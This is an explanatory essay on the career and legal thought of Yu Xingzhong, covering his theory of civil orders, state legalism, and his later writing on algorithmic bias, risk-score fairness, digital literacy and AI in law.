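# Yu Xingzhong: career and legal thought, from the rule of law to artificial intelligence

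## Who is Yu Xingzhong, and how did he become a professor of Chinese law?

Yu Xingzhong (於兴中) is a Chinese legal theorist at the University of Macau, where he directs the Institute of Advanced Studies in Humanities and Social Sciences. His field is jurisprudence, the study of what law is, how legal reasoning works, and what law is for. Much of his writing concerns China and the rule of law, the ideal that known general rules bind everyone, including those who govern. He treats a society built on that ideal as one kind of "civil order" (文明秩序), his term for the overall pattern by which a society is organized.

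People interested in AI are more likely to know him for his work in the last few years. In 2022 he published *Digital Literacy: From Algorithmic Society to Web 3.0*, a book about societies in which algorithms make or shape many social and economic decisions, and his institute holds conferences on the subject. He started out as a teacher of English, and when the book came out he had been teaching law, on and off, since 1986.

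Two records cover most of Yu's career. His curriculum vitae from his time at Cornell (Yu 2016) lists his posts, often with exact dates. A 2023 interview in the University of Macau's magazine adds the people who helped him and his reasons for moving. The interview relies on his own memories, some of them nearly forty years old, and a university magazine has an interest in presenting its professors well. The two records agree on most points, but where their dates differ, the CV is the better guide.

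### An English graduate in a law school

Yu comes from Min county in Gansu, a province in north-west China. In 1977 he sat the first national college entrance examination after the Cultural Revolution, and he then studied English at Lanzhou University, also in Gansu. He earned his B.A. in 1982, with a final-year project on the birth of American national literature.

In 1983 the state, which then assigned Chinese graduates their jobs, sent Yu to the Department of Foreign Languages at the Northwest Institute of Political Science and Law in Xi'an (now the Northwest University of Political Science and Law). There he taught general and legal English, translated legal documents and interpreted for visiting lecturers. According to the University of Macau interview, language departments were peripheral in law schools like this one, and he considered taking a master's degree in law in China to improve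 his prospects.

Yu seems never to have earned a law degree in China, since his CV lists none. He learned law there by translating it and then by teaching it.

An invitation to Australia took Yu out of the language department. In 1985 he met a visiting couple, Eugene Kamenka, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alice Tay, who taught jurisprudence at the University of Sydney. They were working on a book about Marxism in China and wanted someone to translate Chinese material, so they invited him to Kamenka's History of Ideas Unit for eighteen months. His CV lists him as a visiting fellow there from May 1985 to October 1986. Besides translating Chinese laws and articles, he researched economic reform and law in China and sat in on courses in political and legal theory, the history of legal ideas and philosophy. This seems to have been his first sustained study of law, the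 field in which he made his career.

Yu continued to engage with his hosts' work. His CV lists a Chinese edition of Kamenka's selected legal writings, edited by Yu, as forthcoming. His University of Macau law faculty profile, *Xingzhong Yu* (2022), lists a 2022 article surveying the legal thought of Kamenka and Tay.

When Yu came back to Xi'an in 1986, he moved to the Department of Law as a lecturer in jurisprudence and legal theory, having joined the school three years earlier to teach English. The earliest publication on his CV is an introduction to contemporary Western legal philosophy, which appeared in the Chinese journal *Legal Science* in 1988. The subject suited him because he could read the English-language literature directly and had just spent a year and a half among people who wrote it.

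### Columbia and Harvard

A second visitor, R. Randle Edwards, brought Yu to the United States. Edwards, a specialist in Chinese legal history at Columbia Law School, came to Xi'an in 1987 looking for a scholar to help him with the Great Qing Code, the main body of law of China's last imperial dynasty. The code is in Classical Chinese, a literary language different from modern spoken Chinese. Yu had loved classical literature since childhood, and after his time in Australia his English was good enough for the work. He left for New York in 1988. He told the University of Macau that working on the code first drew him to Chinese legal history.

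Yu does not mention the code in his CV. He writes that he was a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School's Center for Chinese Legal Studies from 1988 to 1990, studied American legal pragmatism and its relevance to Chinese legal reform, and audited courses in jurisprudence, contracts, civil procedure, international law and constitutional law. The two accounts are compatible; the code was probably Edwards's project and pragmatism Yu's own. Legal pragmatism treats law as a tool to be judged by its results, and in 1989 Yu published an article on its Chinese form, "Legal Pragmatism in the PRC".

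With Edwards's support he then went to Harvard Law School, where he took two degrees. The LL.M. (Master of Laws) is a one-year degree that American law schools give mostly to people who already have a first degree in law, often from abroad. The S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science) is a research doctorate for future legal scholars and requires a dissertation. Yu was an unusual applicant because he had no first law degree. But by 1990 he had taught jurisprudence at a Chinese law school, spent two years at Columbia and published in the *Journal of Chinese Law*, and Harvard may have accepted these as a substitute.

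His 1991 LL.M. thesis, *Legal Essentialism in the People's Republic of China*, dealt with legal thought in one country. His 1995 S.J.D. dissertation, *A Theory of Civil Order*, presented a general theory of how societies hold together, and he was still publishing on that theory a quarter of a century later.

The dissertation committee consisted of Professors William P. Alford, Mary Ann Glendon and Martha Minow. Glendon is a comparative lawyer, and Minow later became dean of the school. Alford, a historian and scholar of Chinese law, was the main supervisor. He later ran Harvard's graduate and international legal studies as vice dean for nearly twenty years, according to the Harvard International Law Journal's *Tribute to Professor William P. Alford* (2023). Yu was one of the former students and colleagues who wrote for the tribute.

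Yu also had a scholarship. Song names him as a 1995 F.Y. Chang Scholar in *35th Anniversary Celebration of F.Y. Chang Scholarship Held at Harvard Law School*. Julia Chang Bloch, a former American ambassador, and Stuart Bloch endowed the scholarship fund for the study of Chinese law in honour of her father, a 1917 graduate of Harvard Law School. The fund has supported more than 80 Chinese legal scholars. Yu also received his doctorate in 1995, so the date may refer to his graduation rather than the year he received the award.

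### A law firm, two short posts and a politics department

Before going into university teaching, Yu joined the Chicago office of Baker & McKenzie, an international law firm, in November 1995 as an associate and "Chinese Legal Specialist". He advised American clients doing business in China on trade and investment rules, labour law, company law, intellectual property and foreign exchange, and drafted documents in English and Chinese. He spent three years there according to the interview, but a little over two according to the CV, which dates his departure to February 1998. The longer figure perhaps comes from counting the calendar years 1995 to 1998. He continued his theoretical work while at the firm, and in 1997 the journal *Investigation of Culture* published two of his essays on civil order.

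He spent the spring semester of 1998 as a visiting professor at Peking University, where he taught legal reasoning and legal methods and took part in judicial reform projects, some with funding from the Ford Foundation. In September 1998 he returned to Harvard for a year as a senior research fellow, studying American involvement in China's efforts to modernise its legal system since the start of the twentieth century and what later projects could learn from it. In the autumn of 1999, as a lecturer on law at Harvard, he taught a course with Alford on the role of law in Chinese society. He returned to the history of American involvement in 2022, when he and Alford published an article on Roscoe Pound's work in China. Pound, a former dean of Harvard Law School, advised the Chinese government in the 1940s.

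On 3 January 2000, Yu took up his first long-term academic post after his doctorate, as an assistant professor in the Department of Government and Public Administration at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He stayed in that department for seven years. Short biographies tend to omit this, and both Cornell's announcement of his appointment and his University of Macau profile mention only the law faculty in Hong Kong. The omission matters a little because much of what he published in English in these years concerns both law and politics, such as his work on citizenship and ideology in the Chinese constitution and on constitutional development in Hong Kong.

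He was also establishing himself in law during this period. From 2003 he directed a Chinese law programme at the university's Institute of Asia-Pacific Studies. From 2002 he was also "Professor of Law by Special Arrangements" at his old school in Xi'an, where he lectured to postgraduates on comparative legal philosophy over several summers. In 2006 he published *Rule of Law and Civil Orders*, the book most often highlighted in university profiles of him, and he spent that autumn as a visiting associate professor at Harvard.

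In January 2007, some twenty years after his lectureship in Xi'an, he moved to the Hong Kong law faculty as an associate professor. He was associate dean for research from August 2008 to September 2010 and became co-director of the university's Center for Rights and Justice in August 2010. In 2008 he also wrote two commissioned reports on the Ningxia and Xinjiang autonomous regions for a Dutch project that mapped autonomy arrangements.

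### The chairs at Cornell and Macau

Yu became a professor of Chinese law at Cornell. He first spent the autumn semester of 2010 there as a visiting professor, teaching a course on Chinese law and lecturing on traditional Chinese views of justice. The *2011-12 Report* (2012) of the Clarke Program in East Asian Law and Culture, the law school's centre for East Asian studies, announced that he had joined the permanent faculty in January 2012 as the Anthony W. and Lulu C. Wang Professor in Chinese Law. This is an endowed chair. Such chairs are funded by the income from a donor's gift, usually carry the donor's name, and normally go to senior scholars. A chair in a named subject also commits the school to maintaining that subject, which is a significant commitment for an American law school to make to Chinese law.

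Yu said at the time that he expected to teach general and specialised courses in Chinese law, help colleagues whose research touched on it, and build links with universities in Greater China. Between September 2012 and March 2014 he also wrote 23 columns for the Chinese edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, many of them about constitutional government and judicial independence, subjects on which writers in mainland China had limited freedom. In 2014 he published two more Chinese books and his article on "state legalism" in Chinese legal development. His Chinese translation of *Religion Without God*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's last book, appeared in 2015. The CV ends in April 2016, so the second half of his decade at Cornell is less well documented than the first.

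In August 2022 he moved to Macau as a chair professor in the Faculty of Law's Department of Global Legal Studies. ("Chair professor" is a senior rank in Macau and need not involve a donor.) That October he also became director of the Institute of Advanced Studies, a university-wide institute that is meant to bring together researchers from different faculties in the humanities and social sciences. In the law faculty, according to the interview, he helped develop a new English-taught bachelor's degree in Chinese law and global legal studies.

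By then he described his field slightly differently. In 2012 the Clarke Program in East Asian Law and Culture listed his interests as the law of China and its history, constitutional law, social theory, the comparison of legal philosophies and "cultural studies of law". His 2022 University of Macau profile gives the same list, except that "intelligent technology and law" replaces "cultural studies of law". The interest is older than this change suggests, since Yu dates his first work on AI and legal reasoning to 1994, the year before he finished his doctorate.

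He was still director of the institute in January 2026, when the University of Macau's *Academic Staff* page listed him at the head of its staff. The faculty profile that gives him the chair is older, from December 2022, but he was still supervising doctoral students in law in December 2025. A student profile the university published that month, *Xingyu Lin* (2025), names him as the supervisor of an engineering graduate who began a Ph.D. in 2025 and works on AI law, data law and digital literacy. He therefore probably held both posts in 2026. In April 2026 the university's *IAS Newsletter* (2026) announced him as a speaker at a public discussion on 4 May about how teachers should teach, and students learn, now that AI has arrived.

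## What does he argue about the rule of law?

Yu argues that China needs the rule of law, but that it is not enough for a good society. He came to the first view before the second. In *Legal Pragmatism in the People's Republic of China* (1989), he argued that the Communist Party had spent the 1950s denouncing American legal pragmatism but had ended up with its own form of pragmatism.

Yu traces the American school, which judges law by its results, to Roscoe Pound and the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The Chinese version had little direct connection with the American one. No leader or scholar had set out the Chinese version systematically, so Yu pieced it together from speeches, textbooks and legislation. He found that officials treated law as an instrument, derived it from "actuality", subordinated it to policy and did not take individual rights seriously.

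"Actuality" here means whatever the current situation requires. Peng Zhen, a former head of the legislature's standing committee, called actuality the mother and law the child. In practice, Yu wrote, the party decided what actuality was, made a policy to suit it, and turned the policy into law. In the early 1950s actuality meant class struggle, and from December 1978 it meant economic development. China adopted four constitutions between 1954 and 1982, and Yu links each to the politics of its moment. Sentencing changed in the same way. A criminal caught during an anti-crime campaign might get the maximum penalty for a crime that would normally bring a lighter one. Rights did not prevent these changes, because the state had granted them and could take them back.

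Yu wrote that all legislatures respond to circumstances, and that flexibility had helped China pass laws that brought in foreign investment and technology. He objected to pragmatism that was not limited by settled principles. Officials in the United States used law pragmatically, but within a system of such principles. In China only the party could say what actuality required, and Mao had justified the Cultural Revolution in the same terms that later justified the investment laws. People who had no say in this distrusted the law and often preferred to settle disputes without it. Yu wanted law freed from policy, citizens involved in making it, and any pragmatic use of it confined by principles that stay roughly constant.

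He relied mostly on what officials and textbook authors wrote, which is good evidence of legal thought but weaker evidence of how courts behaved. He also compared China with a rather flattering picture of American law. In his later theory he stopped taking that standard for granted and asked what kind of society the rule of law produces.

### The theory of civil orders

Yu developed the theory in his dissertation, then in a 2001 article called "Rule of Law as a Civil Order", and later in the book *Rule of Law and Civil Orders*. The University of Macau lists new Chinese editions of the book in 2016 and 2021 and a Japanese edition in 2022.

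Hu Qida (胡起达, 2015) summarised the theory when he reviewed Yu's *Rule of Law East and West* (2014) for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui*. People have to manage four relations: with each other, with themselves, with society and with nature. A civil order is what lets them do so, and it has four main elements:

- concepts that people generally accept;
- institutions that embody those concepts;
- an authority that settles conflicts between concepts or between institutions;
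- a shared awareness of the order.

Yu then distinguishes three kinds of civil order, which Hu describes roughly as follows.

| | Legal | Moral | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest authority | The law | People of cultivated character | God and his representatives on earth |
| Basis of institutions | Law, in social, political and economic life | Networks of personal relationships | Devotion to God |
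| Outlook of the people | Strong awareness of rights and law | Pride in harmony, shame at going to court | Life takes its meaning from God's will |
| Main examples | Modern Western Europe and the United States | Traditional China and much of Asia in the past | Islamic countries |

Yu also traces different kinds of society to different human faculties, the basic capacities that people share. He made the connection in the title of a 2005 article, "Human Faculties and Human Societies: A Three Dimensional Cultural Epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). Two of the pairings are fairly clear from what he told the University of Macau. He associates reason with rules and individual rights, and so with the legal order, and he associates the heart, or emotional ties, with the Chinese moral tradition. The religious order presumably rests on a spiritual capacity, though this is only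 an inference from the title of his 2015 newspaper essay, "Religion is the Pasture for the Soul". Yu may have added the third faculty after about 2002, since the title of an essay he lists from around then has "two-dimensional" instead of "three dimensional".

### Thin and thick accounts

Most writers define the rule of law by listing what it requires. A "thin" account lists formal requirements: laws should be public, general and consistently applied, for example. A "thick" account adds requirements about what the laws contain, such as protection of basic rights. A state that openly and consistently enforces laws against a religious minority could pass the thin test and would fail the thick one. Chen Yanhong (陳彥宏), in *法治理念的難題及其形塑* ("Problems in the idea of the rule of law and how it takes shape"), draws much the same line between formal and substantive requirements, and puts democratic procedure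 for making laws on the formal side. The choice is still open in China. Yu Haitao, in *The Concept of the Rule of Law*, observes that the country has settled on the rule of law as a goal while its scholars still disagree about what the term means. (He is a different scholar from Yu Xingzhong.)

Yu Xingzhong wanted to replace the distinction. In the abstract of a 2013 conference paper, reproduced in Backer's *International Conference on "The Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics in Transition"* (2013), he promises a critique of it, then immediately proposes treating the rule of law as a legal civil order. Such an order is "external, rights-centered, rule-oriented", and authoritative texts are supreme in it. It has the four elements of any civil order, in legal form: authorities guided by the ideal of the rule of law, concepts centred on rights and rules, institutions, with courts the most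 fundamental, and a public consciousness based on rights and law.

The abstract does not explain the critique, but Yu's alternative suggests what it might be. Both thin and thick accounts describe qualities of a legal system, and a country could enact everything on either list while its people still settled their affairs through connections or official favour. On Yu's account, that country would not yet have the rule of law because it would lack the fourth element. His version is harder to apply, however, because it is much easier to check whether a statute has been published than whether a population has a legal consciousness.

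### What a society of rules leaves out

Yu regards the rule of law as one of three orders, and in a 2002 article, "Is the Rule of Law the Most Ideal Option for Mankind?", he asked whether it is the best of them. In his theory, each order draws mainly on one human capacity, so even a very successful legal order will leave other capacities, and the needs that go with them, poorly served.

Two decades later, he told the University of Macau that modern Western societies, and increasingly the whole world, put rationality, rules and individual rights first, while ancient China had rules but gave more weight to human relationships, or *guanxi*. The word often suggests favouritism, as when someone gets a job through a cousin. Yu acknowledges this but says *guanxi* essentially means the emotional connections between people, such as family members and friends. He thinks a society governed by reason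 and law increasingly needs to attend to these connections. He also holds that law should be founded on moral principles, and that other societies could learn from ideas in China's moral tradition.

Other Chinese scholars were also asking about the limits of the rule of law at the time. Gao Hongjun (高鸿钧, 2003), in *现代法治的困境及其出路* ("The dilemmas of the modern rule of law and the way out"), listed five tensions within it, including between certainty and change and between rules and facts. But Gao held that rule by gods, by virtue and by persons had all lost their basis in modern society, so he proposed a reformed rule of law built on voluntary communities. Yu, by contrast, thinks modern societies can still draw on the moral order.

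It is less clear how they should do so. General rules are partly meant to make judges treat friends and strangers alike, so courts cannot simply take *guanxi* into account. Mediation might suit it better, since the parties often have to go on living or working together. Yu published an essay on the theory of mediation in 2013. In the interview, though, he describes a balance between law and morality as an ideal and does not say which institutions would maintain it.

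### State legalism

Yu argues that China has left the moral order without reaching the legal one. He calls its position "state legalism", which he defines in *State Legalism and the Public/Private Divide in Chinese Legal Development* (2014) as "a combination of authoritarian ideology and distorted liberal legal institutions". In his account, the state makes, interprets and enforces the law, and so stands above it. Law is one means of control among several, and policy can override it. Courts resemble other government offices, and the public can hardly tell judges from police officers.

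The concept combines the subjects of his master's thesis and his 1989 article. Legal essentialism holds that one decisive characteristic makes law what it is, and Chinese Marxists took this to be the will of the ruling class. Pragmatism lets that class use law for whatever it currently needs. Together they explain how the same theory could serve the suppression of "class enemies" in the 1950s and a market economy after 1978.

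Yu's main thesis in the article is the narrower claim that accepting the distinction between public and private law helped China to develop private rights. Public law governs the state and its dealings with citizens, while private law governs dealings among citizens, such as contracts and property.

Imperial China had detailed codes (the Tang Code of 653 had 502 articles), but they did not separate civil from criminal law, and Yu classes them all as public law because they were the emperor's orders. Confucian ethics also applied the same standards to family and public life. Confucius approved of a son who concealed his father's theft of a sheep, and Mencius thought a king whose father had committed a crime should run away with him to the seaside. No concept of private rights developed. The distinction between public and private law came from the West with the European-style codes of the Republic,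 after 1911.

The Communist government abolished those codes, and its scholars rejected the distinction between public and private law as bourgeois. Several of their six arguments rested on the claim that public and individual interests are the same under socialism, so private law has nothing to protect. The Chinese word for "private" also suggests "selfish", and political campaigns turned it into a term of abuse. Even the drafters of the General Principles of Civil Law, in force from 1987, wrote "individual property" and "citizen's property" to avoid the word.

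By then the reforms that began in 1978 had produced large numbers of private businesses, which for years were called "citizen-operated" enterprises. Legal recognition came slowly. The 1982 constitution protected an "individual economy" as a complement to the socialist one, a 1999 amendment protected the "private" sector by name, and in 2004 the state promised to encourage and support it.

Homeowners also pushed for change. Local governments were demolishing homes to make way for development and compensating owners only for the building, not for the right to use the land, which could be worth far more. In March 2004 the legislature amended the constitution to protect lawful private property and provide for compensation when the state takes it. That spring a Beijing couple, the Huangs, successfully resisted eviction by showing officials the constitution. Thirty-eight households in the city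 of Kaifeng also invoked it against demolition.

The Property Rights Law followed in 2007, after a delay. Gong Xiantian, a Marxist law professor at Peking University, had petitioned against the draft, arguing that it would protect a rich man's limousine and a beggar's stick equally. Yu welcomed the law but doubted that its equal protection would mean much, because it did not define the public interest and in practice the public side always won. In Chongqing, for example, the authorities ordered one person to demolish his house because it was ugly and spoiled the city's image.

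In the last stage, the line between public and private law blurred again. The state supervises private contracts and advertising, while government bodies hold shares and enter into land contracts. Chinese scholars have also adopted a German category, "social law", for fields such as labour law that are both public and private.

Yu concludes that the distinction is artificial and may not matter in some other legal systems, but that it helped China and is still useful there. Before the reforms, China's legal system was only a political tool. Afterwards its task was also, "at least theoretically", to protect individual rights.

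The history supports a weaker claim better than it supports this one. Yu himself says the authorities recognised private businesses because they contributed to growth, so the legal distinction may have been as much a result of the change as a cause. The eviction cases are his best evidence that legal wording had some effect of its own, since the Huangs had little else to rely on. But they relied on a clause protecting property, which a country could adopt without any general theory of public and private law.

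Hu left open whether state legalism is a stage on the way to the rule of law, a lasting Chinese variant or a deformed legal culture. In the article Yu leans towards the last, since he calls the institutions "distorted". Later events fit only part of his description. Zhang and Ginsburg, writing after the constitutional amendments of 2018, argue that under Xi Jinping the party has centralised power in a highly legalistic way, strengthening courts against other state and party bodies and insisting on legal professionalism. Their account is consistent with Yu's description of law as an instrument of the state, but not with his description of courts as no different from any other office.

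### Is he consistent?

While he was writing about the limits of the rule of law, Yu was also advocating it to Chinese newspaper readers. Seven of his 23 columns for the Chinese *Wall Street Journal*, all published between September 2012 and June 2013, have the constitution or constitutionalism in their titles. Those he lists include "Constitutional Commitment and Judicial Independence", "Implementing Constitutional Review Symbolizes the Beginning of a Modern Society" and "Can the Supreme People's Court Exercise the Power of Constitutional Review?" Constitutional review is the power to strike down laws that conflict with the constitution. The title of another column, "Having Rules Does Not Mean Having the Law", could summarize his case against state legalism.

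The two positions are compatible if "incomplete" means that the rule of law should be added to, not replaced. Yu seems to mean this. The title of his November 2013 magazine article, "Toward and Beyond the Rule of Law", puts reaching the rule of law before going beyond it. A country whose courts cannot restrain its government has a different problem from a country whose citizens deal with each other only through rules and rights. This view also separates him from some of the scholars Seppänen describes in *Ideological Renewal and Nostalgia in China's "Avant-Garde" Legal Scholarship*, who sought alternatives to the liberal rule of law in Confucian virtue ethics, among other places.

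Some tension remains, because Yu values the moral tradition in one place and treats it as an obstacle in another. In the 2014 article he says that Chinese people resist modern law partly because they are used to obeying moral standards instead. The story of the stolen sheep is a good example of the family feeling that he thinks rule-governed societies neglect, yet he uses it to explain why China had no private rights. He could say that such loyalty is admirable within a family and harmful as a principle of government, but then he needs something like the public/private line to separate the two.

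Making morality the foundation of law also poses a problem, because someone has to decide what morality requires. In 1989 Yu complained that only the party could say what "actuality" required. If the party also decides what morality requires, little has changed. Independent courts with the power of constitutional review would be part of an answer, which is a reason to move toward the rule of law before trying to move beyond it.

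### Can one faculty explain a civilisation?

The theory can be criticised for reducing whole civilisations to single faculties. Traditional China had elaborate legal codes and a school of thinkers, the Legalists, who wanted rulers to govern by law. Yu himself writes of China's "strict and powerful legal tradition". Islamic societies have one of the world's most developed traditions of legal reasoning, so it is odd to contrast them with societies of law. Western Europe had powerful churches and close-knit families while it was building its legal institutions.

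His best reply is that the three orders are simplified models of what dominates in a society, not of everything in it. A moral order can therefore contain a great deal of law, as long as law is not the final authority. Hu notes that the three orders closely resemble the familiar Christian, Confucian and Islamic civilisations, but adds that a civil order is only a society's basic framework, while a civilisation includes everything down to daily life.

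In a more recent work, *Normative Dualism*, Yu (2025) argues that Chinese governments have typically used one or more systems of norms to maintain order and a separate one to punish disorder. He says the practice began more than three thousand years ago and continues today. The imperial codes fit this account as the system of punishment, with moral teaching as the system for maintaining order. But the argument also raises a problem for his earlier account. If China has combined the two systems for three millennia and still does, state legalism looks less like a midpoint between a moral and a legal order and more like the latest version of a long-standing arrangement.

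The reply works better for the three orders than for the faculties. Yu's four elements can be used to identify what dominates a society, by asking which authority settles conflicts, which institutions matter most and what people are ashamed of. No comparable test shows that a society rests on reason or on the heart. Confucian scholars reasoned carefully about family duty, and people who claim their rights in court are often angry or afraid. Yu could drop the faculties and keep his description of the three orders, but his claim that a legal order leaves people's emotional needs unmet depends on them much more. To defend that claim, he would have to show what people in such societies lack.

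## How did he turn to artificial intelligence, and what does he say about it?

Yu first approached AI as a problem in legal logic and only much later as a social problem. He dates his first work on it to 1994, but his CV of April 2016 lists only one article on the subject, "Artificial Intelligence, Defeasible Reasoning and Law", from 2005. The University of Macau credits him with almost three decades of research on technology and law, but for most of that time the CV lists no publications on AI.

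The 2005 article seems to have come out of his broader interest in how lawyers reason. It appeared in the third issue of the Chinese series *Legal Thinking and Legal Method*. He had written about analogies in law for the first issue, in 2002, and about forms of legal reasoning for the second, in 2003.

### Reasoning with exceptions

In defeasible reasoning, conclusions hold by default, but new information can overturn them even if nothing said earlier was false. Suppose a shop sues a girl called Ann for the price of a coat. She agreed to buy it, and people have to pay for what they agree to buy, so she owes the money. Ann then shows that she was fifteen at the time, and under English law most contracts do not bind children. The shop answers that it was January and she had no other coat. Children do have to pay a reasonable price for necessities, so Ann owes money after all.

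Classical logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more premises. A programmer could write every exception into the original rule, but then the shop would have to prove at the outset that none of them applied. Courts instead require the shop to prove the agreement and Ann to bring up her age. In *Argumentation in AI and law*, Sartor argues that deduction misses important aspects of legal reasoning and that an adequate model has to allow for defeasibility. Li, Lei and colleagues (2024) attribute the need for defeasibility to exceptions and conflicts between rules.

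In *法律人工智能的論證功能與模型建構* ("The argumentative functions of legal AI and how to model them"), Feng Mingkun (封明坤) distinguishes symbolic systems, which work through explicit rules and arguments, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Feng prefers the symbolic approach because judges have to give reasons as well as results. Yu probably started with symbolic systems, since they dominated research on AI and law in 1994. A lawyer using one could at least see which rule or exception had produced an answer, and Yu's later complaints are mostly about systems that do not show this.

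### The Singapore talk

Yu turned to the social effects of AI sometime between his 2016 CV and April 2019, when he gave a talk at Singapore Management University (SMU). By then his biography listed "new technologies and law" among his interests. The talk's abstract, in SMU's *Xingzhong Yu on Algorithms and Social Injustice* (2019), recommends a "cautious and enlightened attitude" to AI. His slides, SMU's *Algorithms and Social Injustice*, contain more of the argument.

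He began with how organisations already used algorithms: to sort job applications, allocate social services, set insurance terms, grant credit, choose who sees housing advertisements, and estimate whether someone will commit a crime. He then named six problems: bias, opacity, control, "technological redlining", a lack of auditing standards, and a "world without mind". Redlining was the practice of American lenders refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, often Black ones, and software can shut people out in a similar way. "World Without Mind" is the title of a book by the journalist Franklin Foer, who argues that the big internet companies are leaving people no room for private thought.

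Most of the talk's evidence came from books like Foer's. Virginia Eubanks wrote of a "digital poorhouse", in which automated welfare decisions carry on old moral judgements about the poor. Safiya Noble argued that search engines, run by a few companies with private interests, favour white people. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil called an algorithm an "opinion embedded in mathematics", a phrase Yu still liked in 2023. All of this was about the United States or Britain, and the slides contain no Chinese example, which is surprising because Yu had written about Chinese law for thirty years.

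Yu gave seven causes. Two concern the technology: outsiders cannot tell how an input becomes an output, and programs change too quickly for anyone to keep up. Two more are people's biases and the "dark side" of human nature. The other three are that a few companies hold most of the data, that existing law does not cover the new relations technology creates, and that people accept the harms because the benefits seem larger. The list is uneven, since his examples of the dark side, gene editing and military technology, have little to do with who gets a loan.

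The most original part of the slides is his list of three kinds of inequality: an "ontological" inequality of resources, a "teleological" inequality of distribution and an "epistemological" inequality that he linked to alienation. He did not argue for them in the slides. Ontology concerns what exists, teleology concerns purposes, and epistemology concerns knowledge, so one guess is that he meant people differ in what they have, whether the system serves their purposes, and whether they can understand it.

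Only two of his seven strategies depend on law or policy. Companies should answer for the results of their algorithms, and the state should supervise them. As an example he cited a bill, introduced in the US Congress that month, that would have made large companies audit their machine-learning systems for bias. The bill did not pass. The other five strategies try to change what people know and expect:

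- scholars should tell the public about the advantages and disadvantages of algorithms;
- people should learn that they have rights over their data;
- they should become more aware of their rights as consumers;
- they should give up the belief that technology will solve everything;
- they should learn to understand data and algorithms.

Yu said that consumer rights would be the most significant human rights of the algorithmic age. This fits badly with his own examples. Someone a court classes as dangerous, or a welfare office turns down, is not its customer and cannot go elsewhere.

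### The risk scores

His most detailed example was about courts. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the risk scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked how many faced new charges within two years. Yu quoted its finding that only 20 percent of the people predicted to commit violent crimes went on to do so.

Violent crime is rare enough that even a useful predictor will often be wrong, so the 20 percent figure is not as bad as it sounds. If one in twenty people arrested went on to commit a violent crime (an invented figure), a group in which one in five did so would be four times as likely as average to commit one. This doesn't settle whether jailing anyone is justified. The 20 percent figure also isn't evidence of bias, since a tool could be equally unreliable for everyone.

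As separate evidence of bias, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups because Black and white defendants who received it reoffended at similar rates. Both sides' figures were roughly right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, then proved that an imperfect tool generally cannot be fair in both senses when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

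Suppose, for example, that the tool catches 60 percent of reoffenders in each group, and that 75 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| All people flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get the label as a harmless person in group B, even though the label is equally reliable for both groups. To change this, the tool would have to be less reliable for one group or miss more of that group's reoffenders.

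The dispute was nearly three years old when Yu spoke, but his slides give only ProPublica's accuracy figure. The dispute matters for his proposals because an auditor has to know which kind of fairness to test for. A legislature or a court has to make that choice, because better data and more careful designers will not settle it, and should probably say openly what it is giving up.

### Digital literacy

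Most of Yu's strategies in Singapore were about educating people, which was also the subject of his 2022 book, *Digital Literacy*. According to the University of Macau, the newspaper *Legal Weekly* named it one of the year's ten best books on the rule of law.

He presented the book in a lecture on 18 November 2022. According to the University of Macau's report of the lecture, digital literacy has eight components, including practical skills, online safety, creativity, collaboration and critical thinking. Yu defines it more briefly as command of basic digital technologies and full awareness of how their use affects society. The second requirement distinguishes his idea from ordinary computer training. By his definition, someone who can build a hiring algorithm but has never considered whom it excludes would not be fully digitally literate.

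He told the audience that life in an algorithmic society is demanding, that people without considerable education find it hard to adapt, and that some of them are "forced to become idlers". In the 2023 interview he called the wider problem a digital divide. He said that the companies that own the best algorithms become far more productive and people who can use them get better careers, but not everyone has the chance to learn. He wanted governments to act before the gap widened.

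In the lecture, Yu also discussed two ideas then in fashion, the Metaverse and Web 3.0. The Metaverse was a plan for shared virtual worlds. Yu thought it appealed to people's love of play, gambling and profit, and called it the "Eden of game capitalism". Web 3.0 was a proposal to rebuild the internet so that users, rather than large platforms, would own their data. Yu said it solved neither the existing web's privacy problems nor the problem of keeping order online. He recommended "digital minimalism", which roughly means using less technology and using it deliberately.

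His scepticism about both has proved justified. The advice is less convincing, because minimalism suits people who can opt out but doesn't help someone whose job application an algorithm has already rejected.

OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the lecture. According to the University of Macau, Yu told a round table the following February that ChatGPT was a revolutionary innovation that could drive social progress. He also called language a form of human existence and said that ChatGPT's growing command of it was a challenge for society. He described his position as "technorealism", a middle ground between technological utopianism and neo-Luddism, the rejection of new technology. For him this means judging technologies by what they can do now, without speculating about future utopias.

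In the interview he applied this to lawyers. AI was making progress in checking whether companies comply with the law, drafting contracts and predicting sentences, and he expected lawyers who could use technology to replace those who could not. His prediction depends on the work still needing roughly as many lawyers, which is much less certain now that AI can do more of it unaided. If fewer are needed, technical skill may not protect a lawyer's job. Iris Eisenberger, a professor of innovation and public law in Vienna, made a similar point at a conference that Yu's institute held in November 2025. She wrote in her abstract, in the University of Macau's *Keynote Speakers*, that theory, argument and a general education may again become the most important things for lawyers to learn.

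Yu has said little in public about AI policy since 2023. He opened the institute's first international conference on digital literacy by complaining of the topic's "current serious neglect", the University of Macau reported. He also joined a discussion with experts working on a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence for China, but the university attributes no opinion to him in its account of the meeting.

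### The murdered grandfather

Yu's main doubt about AI in law is that it lacks moral judgement. In the interview, he gave the example of a man who killed his grandfather to inherit his estate. The law allowed the man to inherit, but most people thought this was wrong, and eventually a judge used the principle of "unjust enrichment" to stop him.

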